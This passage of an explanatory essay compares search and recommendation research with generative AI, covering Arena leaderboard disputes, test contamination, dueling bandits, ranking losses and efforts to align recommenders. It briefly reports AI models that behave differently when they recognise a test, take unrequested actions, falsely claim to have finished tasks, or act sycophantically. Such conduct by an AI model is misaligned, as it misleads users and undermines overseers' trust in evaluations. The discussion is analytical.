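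Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. They do, and chance easily explains the gap. But a company that publishes only the higher score still gains four places, at least until more votes come in.

Larger gains are possible when the versions really differ. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena considers it good if private testing helps a company find its best model, so the disagreement depends partly on whether the version voters like best is the best one. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to voters that differed from the one it released to the public. Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reprinted by the programmer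 Simon Willison (2025).

Singh and colleagues found that adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. As Arena correctly pointed out, they measured this on a separate set of 500 prompts with a language model as the judge, not on the leaderboard itself. The experiment still shows that training on similar prompts can raise a score substantially, but Singh and colleagues saw little benefit on other tasks. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received less than a third.

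Arena denied favouring anyone. It said it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as its system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first responses did not address the unpublished scores. Arena later promised that, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The new votes reduce the effect of luck on the score but don't show how the other versions did.

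Arena also has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). TREC, which a US government agency runs, never depended on fees from the groups it tested.

### Test questions in the training data

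The web text in a language model's training data may include the questions and answers from a fixed test. Arena largely avoids this problem because its prompts are fresh. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of a test's 100 questions and can solve 60% of the rest. It scores 30 + 42 = 72. A model that was trained on none of the questions and can solve 65% of them scores 65, so the weaker model ranks first.

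Search and recommendation researchers could always tune a system to a public test, and many did, but this was a deliberate choice that a reader could often find in the code. A language model's developer can include test questions in the training data without knowing it, and outsiders usually can't inspect that data. This problem now affects recommendation too. Said and colleagues cite evidence that language models have memorised common recommendation data sets and are more accurate on the data they have memorised. A model that appears to infer a viewer's taste may be partly reproducing her memorised ratings.

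Developers can write new questions or keep a test secret, but a secret test is harder for others to check. Neither remedy helps if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Search engines in the early years of TREC did not have this problem, because they ranked documents the same way whether or not anyone was testing them. Arena gave this problem as a reason for a new leaderboard when it announced funding in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). The leaderboard compares how often models take actions nobody requested, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely say that they have finished a task.

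## Why do some lessons cross between the fields and others not?

Scientists can publish everything needed for a discovery without anyone making it, if nobody reads all the relevant papers together. Don Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes the most interesting case as two sets of papers that together imply something neither states, but that don't cite each other and that other papers seldom or never cite together.

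Swanson's first example was Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on how dietary fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. For instance, the first set reported that fish oil can make blood less viscous, and the second that these patients can have abnormally viscous blood. Anyone who read both sets could guess that fish oil might help, but articles in either set almost never cited articles in the other.

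Researchers in Albany, New York, then tested fish oil on 32 patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes among those taking it. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, cold no longer brought on an attack in 5 of 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients with an underlying disease did not benefit. Swanson's letter *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989) cited the trial as support for the method.

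The success is less impressive than it sounds. In the published test, the probability of getting a split like 5 of 11 versus 1 of 9 by chance is 5%, but an exact calculation gives about 12%. There is still no high-quality evidence that omega-3 supplements are an effective treatment for Raynaud's. The Albany researchers also gave their own physiological reason for the trial, so they may have had the idea independently.

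The connection between fish oil and Raynaud's was also much harder to spot in advance than it looks now. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked the possible indirect links to Raynaud's by how many intermediate topics they shared, and fish oil came 1,025th. Specialisation makes such connections harder to find because it creates more pairs of fields to check. Ten specialties form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950. Small and Garfield (1989), replying to Swanson, suggested that the link might run through a third group of papers about blood, and longer chains like this would multiply the possibilities further.

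Swanson's own idea had trouble crossing fields. Spasser (1997), in *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge*, found that library and information scientists had paid it considerable attention, while medical researchers rarely cited it and were dismissive when they did.

### The argument in five premises

It is tempting to argue that chatbots have a fish oil problem. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

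1. Machine learning, search and recommendation are separate research fields.
2. Their systems share a structure, so they can fail in the same ways.
3. Search or recommendation researchers have already learned a lesson about one of these failures.
4. The people who build and discuss generative AI lack that lesson.
5. They lack it because of the boundary between the fields.

The argument holds only if all five claims are true. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance.

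Machine learning papers cite search research at most 0.3 times as often as chance would predict, which supports the claim that the fields are separate. But they are less separate than Swanson's two sets of papers, which had almost no contact. Even at that rate, there can be many citations between large fields, and researchers also carry ideas with them when they change jobs.

The claim that the systems share a structure needs evidence that the same cause produces the same failure in both kinds of system. A diagram in which a system selects something, people respond and the response shapes the next selection isn't enough, because it would also fit a restaurant that revises its menu. There is some evidence for position bias, which affects the hearts users give as well as their clicks. There is none for exposure bias when paid raters compare two answers, because the raters see both.

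For a lesson to cross, the older field must also have established it, and people often retell lessons with more confidence than the research supports. For example, correcting clicks for the position of results did not consistently improve Baidu's rankings as judged by experts, and switching Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed had no measurable effect on their political attitudes.

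Showing that the generative AI discussion lacks a lesson is hard because it would take a systematic search. A few papers can only illustrate the difficulty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) discusses research on "dueling bandits", which began with search engines. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) briefly raises the question of whether recommenders should follow people's stated or implied preferences, though the 2017 paper it cites for this is about whether robots should be obedient. Han and colleagues credited recommendation research when they trained Meta's assistant on heart reactions, and Carroll, a co-author of Williams's study of manipulative chatbots, had earlier simulated recommenders. The claim that a lesson is missing is false if it means that nobody looked, but people may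 still have missed a particular lesson.

Blaming the boundary between fields for a missed lesson requires evidence that researchers would have learned the lesson without that boundary. The best objection to blaming it is that researchers also overlook work close to their own. Two of Swanson and Smalheiser's seven examples concern links between a drug or hormone and Alzheimer's disease. In both, papers on the two topics already cited each other, yet Swanson and Smalheiser still found connections that nobody had reported. Lambert and colleagues observe that papers on RLHF rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone is trying to achieve from their behaviour, even though it belongs to the same field and is closely related to training a reward model. They mostly attribute the neglect to the engineering work that led to a stable version of RLHF.

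### From comparing rankings to comparing answers

The best-documented crossing started with Joachims's argument that clicks are more reliable as comparisons than as votes. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) proposed a way for a search engine to learn from comparisons while people use it. In the ordinary bandit problem, a gambler chooses a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and sees what it pays. In the dueling version, the gambler learns only which of two machines did better. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues) studied the case with a fixed number of options.

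Suppose a search engine gives word matching a weight of 1.0 and freshness a weight of 0.5. It tries a random change, say to 1.3 and 0.9, and merges the results of the old and new rankings into one list. If searchers click more of the new ranking's results, the engine moves a fifth of the way towards it, to 1.06 and 0.58. The step is small because one comparison can easily be wrong. After thousands of comparisons, the weights should drift towards a ranking people prefer, without anyone having to score a ranking on an absolute scale.

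Yue and Joachims assumed that every option has a hidden value, and that an option wins more often the further its value exceeds its rival's. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) traces this assumption in preference learning theory to Yue and Joachims's paper. Dueling bandits are the special case in which the system makes one choice at a time. *Dueling RL* (2021) extended the comparisons to whole sequences of actions, such as two attempts by a robot at the same task.

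Bandit researchers also had a solution for preferences that run in a circle. If raters always prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no answer beats both others. But a system that picks each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any rival, counting a tie as half a win. Wang and colleagues use this solution, called a von Neumann winner, for preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula.

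This lineage doesn't prove that RLHF came from search. The Bradley–Terry formula is older than either field's use of it, and Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF's optimisation methods to control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other physical systems. Rafailov and colleagues also note that in a dueling bandits problem, new comparisons arrive as the system learns, whereas language models typically learn from a fixed batch.

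That difference has since created an opportunity for more borrowing. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) proposes having a language model write many answers and using a bandit method to choose which two to show a person. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) cites both Yue and Joachims and early work on training language models from preferences, so the two lines of research are still connected.

### Rediscovering the ranking losses

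In other cases, researchers noticed a method's resemblance to earlier work in another field only after the method existed. *LiPO* (2024) proves that when there are two answers to compare, direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of loss as RankNet, the search-ranking method of 2005. Another method of training language models uses a loss that matches the one Joachims used for clicks in 2002. Two fields can reach the same formula from a common source, so these equivalences are not evidence that language model researchers copied from search research.

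The equivalences made it easier to borrow more methods. Search researchers also had losses for ranking a whole list at once, which *LiPO* applies to language models. Suppose a rater ranks three answers, and a model gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0, in the same order. One such loss takes the probability that the model would pick the first answer from all three, e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67, and multiplies it by the probability that it would then pick the second from the remaining two, 0.73. This gives the rater's order a probability of 0.49, and training adjusts the model to raise it. Treating the list as three separate pairs would discard the information that one person ranked all three answers together.

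Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, treat a language model as a search system. The model generates answers, much as the first stage of a search engine retrieves documents, and the reward model ranks those answers. They argue that developers underuse several techniques from search.

One of these is training on "hard negatives", meaning wrong answers that are hard to tell from right ones. If a model scores a good answer about the flood 5 points above an unrelated answer about football, the loss on this pair under the Bradley–Terry formula is only 0.007, so the model learns almost nothing from it. If the good answer is just 0.5 points ahead of a plausible but wrong answer about the flood, the loss is 0.47, about 70 times as large. Jin and colleagues rank wrong answers by difficulty, from a random unrelated answer up to a mistake the model makes even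 when restricted to its most probable words.

A method that used techniques from search to train language models raised their scores by 38.9% and 13.7% on two benchmarks. These are relative gains, so the first could mean going from 20 to about 28 out of 100. The experiment shows that these techniques can help, but not that their absence was a serious problem.

### Do methods travel more easily than warnings?

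Methods have also moved quickly into recommendation and out of search. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The next year, Wang-Cheng Kang and Julian McAuley used its central mechanism in a recommender that predicts a person's next choice from the sequence of past ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues coined the term retrieval-augmented generation for having a language model use retrieved documents to produce its answer, and within a few years the technique was standard in chatbots.

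Warnings about what happens after a system goes live seem to spread between the fields more slowly than new methods do. A researcher can try a new loss function on an existing benchmark in a few days and publish if the score improves. Facebook's finding that extra notifications reduced use over a year is much harder to reuse. It depends on the product and its users, and checking it on a chatbot would take another year and access to millions of people. Acting on it could also lower the metric a team is judged by.

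The pattern has exceptions, and the evidence for it is a few well-known cases. Some warnings have crossed between fields as methods. Propensity weighting, for example, moved from search to recommendation and then to preference data, partly because it is a formula that people can add to their code.

A warning can also cross between fields along with a method when the same people need both. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) trains a language model to suggest search queries, using clicks as a sign of what people want. It warns that clicks are noisy and that most suggestions get none. It therefore first trains a smaller model to predict clicks, then scores each list of suggestions by the chance that at least one gets a click. If three suggestions have chances of 10%, 5% and 2%, the list scores 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 16%. The design takes account of the lesson from search that clicks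 are unreliable, but its target is still a click.

*User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a similar case on a live service. One language model suggests new interests for a user, and another selects among them based on how users have responded to earlier suggestions. The paper cites research on feedback loops in recommenders and OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions. In live tests, exploration was more efficient and engagement was higher.

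But researchers in the older field aren't always cautious. *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (2025) trains a recommender that talks to its users, with a reward based partly on patterns of engagement. It reports better recommendations and better "proxies of overall satisfaction" on two datasets of recorded conversations. Recommendation researchers have long known that recorded data can't show how people would respond to a new system, so a boundary between the fields doesn't explain the choice of test.

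### Different words for the same problem

Different vocabulary may also keep lessons from crossing between the fields. Someone who searches for research on "reward models" may never find work on "rerankers". The first five rows of the table follow Jin and colleagues' comparison.

| Search | Language models | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Prompt | A prompt can ask for something new, such as a poem |
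| Document collection | All possible answers | Nobody can judge more than a tiny sample of the answers |
| Retriever, which shortlists documents | Language model, which proposes answers | A retriever can't invent a document |
| Reranker, which reorders the shortlist | Reward model, which scores answers | Raters may reward tone and length as well as relevance |
| Recall@N: the top N documents include a relevant one | Pass@N: N attempts include a correct answer | A searcher can scan N documents, but a chatbot user usually sees one answer |
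| Click | Thumbs-up or heart | People click before reading and react afterwards |

The second row shows the limits of the comparison. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers. A search engine's collection is vastly smaller and consists of texts that somebody chose to write.

A word can also mislead when it has more than one meaning. In reinforcement learning, a "value" is an estimate of future reward, whereas in ordinary speech people's values are what they consider important or right. Lambert and colleagues argue that this overlap confuses the RLHF literature. Methods from control theory also assume that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward, which fits a motor better than a person, whose preferences can change.

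Differences in vocabulary now seem a weaker explanation for why lessons fail to cross than they would have been in 1986. Embeddings can match texts that share no words, and a chatbot can usually name the search equivalent of a machine learning term. But these tools help only people who suspect that another field has worked on their problem. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* extends Swanson's idea and counts, as one kind of undiscovered knowledge, a published qualification that nobody has connected to the hypothesis it qualifies. A developer who assumes that hearts are a sign of quality may have no particular reason to look for published qualifications of that assumption.

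Separate conferences have a similar, limited effect. Yue and Joachims published their paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, so machine learning researchers didn't have to follow search research to find it. Ideas with proofs and algorithms are probably easier to publish at another field's conference than studies of users, which even reviewers in recommendation have criticised for not improving an algorithm. If so, conferences spread methods between fields more than they spread findings about people.

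### Attempts to join the discussions

Some researchers have tried to connect recommendation with AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. In a 2019 essay on an effective altruism forum, Vendrov and Nixon argued for aligning recommenders with what users would want if they had more information and time to think. They believed this would help align future AI that has human-level abilities. Both problems require systems that resist manipulation, learn from limited human feedback and understand wishes expressed in words. Recommenders already had billions of users and determined attackers, so researchers could quickly learn which ideas worked.

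Vendrov and Nixon estimated the benefits of better recommendations. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time each year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. They stressed that such figures were speculative, and gave about a 30% chance that their model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

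The essay originally blamed recommenders for a range of harms, including damaged relationships and political radicalization. In October 2021, after a reader objected, Vendrov and Nixon added that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative", but that their main argument did not depend strongly on it. This is reasonable for the shared technical problems. But if nobody knows what harm a recommender does, it's hard to tell whether a change will help. For instance, a feed based on people's considered judgements might remove the light entertainment that many of them want.

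The correction also shows the risk of carrying lessons between fields too eagerly. Anyone who had treated the original passage as an established finding about recommenders and applied it to chatbots would have spread a claim that the correction later qualified. Critics of the comparison object that alignment researchers mainly worry about systems that make plans in new situations, while most recommenders repeat what has worked before.

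Vendrov and Nixon's essay suggested, among other things, a recommender that takes long-term goals in ordinary language. Six years later, Carroll and colleagues built CTRL-Rec, which uses a language model to do something close to this. Here generative AI helped recommendation, although Vendrov and Nixon had expected most of the benefit to go the other way. *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (2026) also proposes using language models in recommenders, to read comments and reviews, because a click doesn't show why someone liked an item.

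Vendrov and Nixon also worked with Jonathan Stray and others on a 2021 paper about aligning recommenders. In 2022 Stray led a larger group that wrote *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, which aimed to give people from computing, social science, ethics and law a common language. The group included Boutilier and Ekstrand from recommendation research and Dylan Hadfield-Menell from AI alignment. They proposed a set of values relevant to recommenders and examined how to measure and design for them. They also examined how policy could encourage companies to adopt these values, which matters because a shared vocabulary doesn't give a company a reason to use it.

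### Secrecy, incentives and real differences

Swanson wrote about public knowledge, but some of the most useful evidence about ranking systems was private. Outsiders learned what Facebook's staff knew about viral posts only after the 2021 leak, so a chatbot researcher could have read every recommendation paper in 2020 without learning this. Merging the research fields wouldn't remove this barrier, which is between companies and everyone else.

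In other cases, the people in charge had a relevant warning and acted against it. OpenAI released its April 2025 update despite its own guidelines on sycophancy and some testers' doubts. Another paper about engagement probably would not have changed that decision. Facebook likewise weakened its "good for the world" ranking when people opened the app less. Incentives explain these decisions better than ignorance does, although OpenAI might have given its testers' doubts more weight if it had known how often A/B tests mislead.

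Some lessons also need new evidence before anyone can apply them to generated text. Propensity weighting for unseen results, for example, does not correct for a rater's preference for long answers, so developers lost little by ignoring it in that setting. No one in either field could have known how large the length bias in reward models was until researchers tested for it.

Researchers can even ignore a well-known lesson from their own field. Benigni and colleagues found weak baselines in recommendation papers from SIGIR 2023 and 2024, years after researchers in the same field had warned against them. The habit probably survived because a weak baseline makes a paper easier to publish.

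The boundary between the fields is a more convincing explanation for why Meta's assistant, trained on users' heart reactions, learned to say goodbye early. The recommendation papers that Han and colleagues credited were not about correcting biased feedback. Correcting for a reply's place in the conversation would have been easy to try, and Meta had no commercial reason to want an assistant that ended conversations too soon. A search researcher on the team could plausibly have made a difference, which is much harder to believe of a decision where the fix would have lost the company users.
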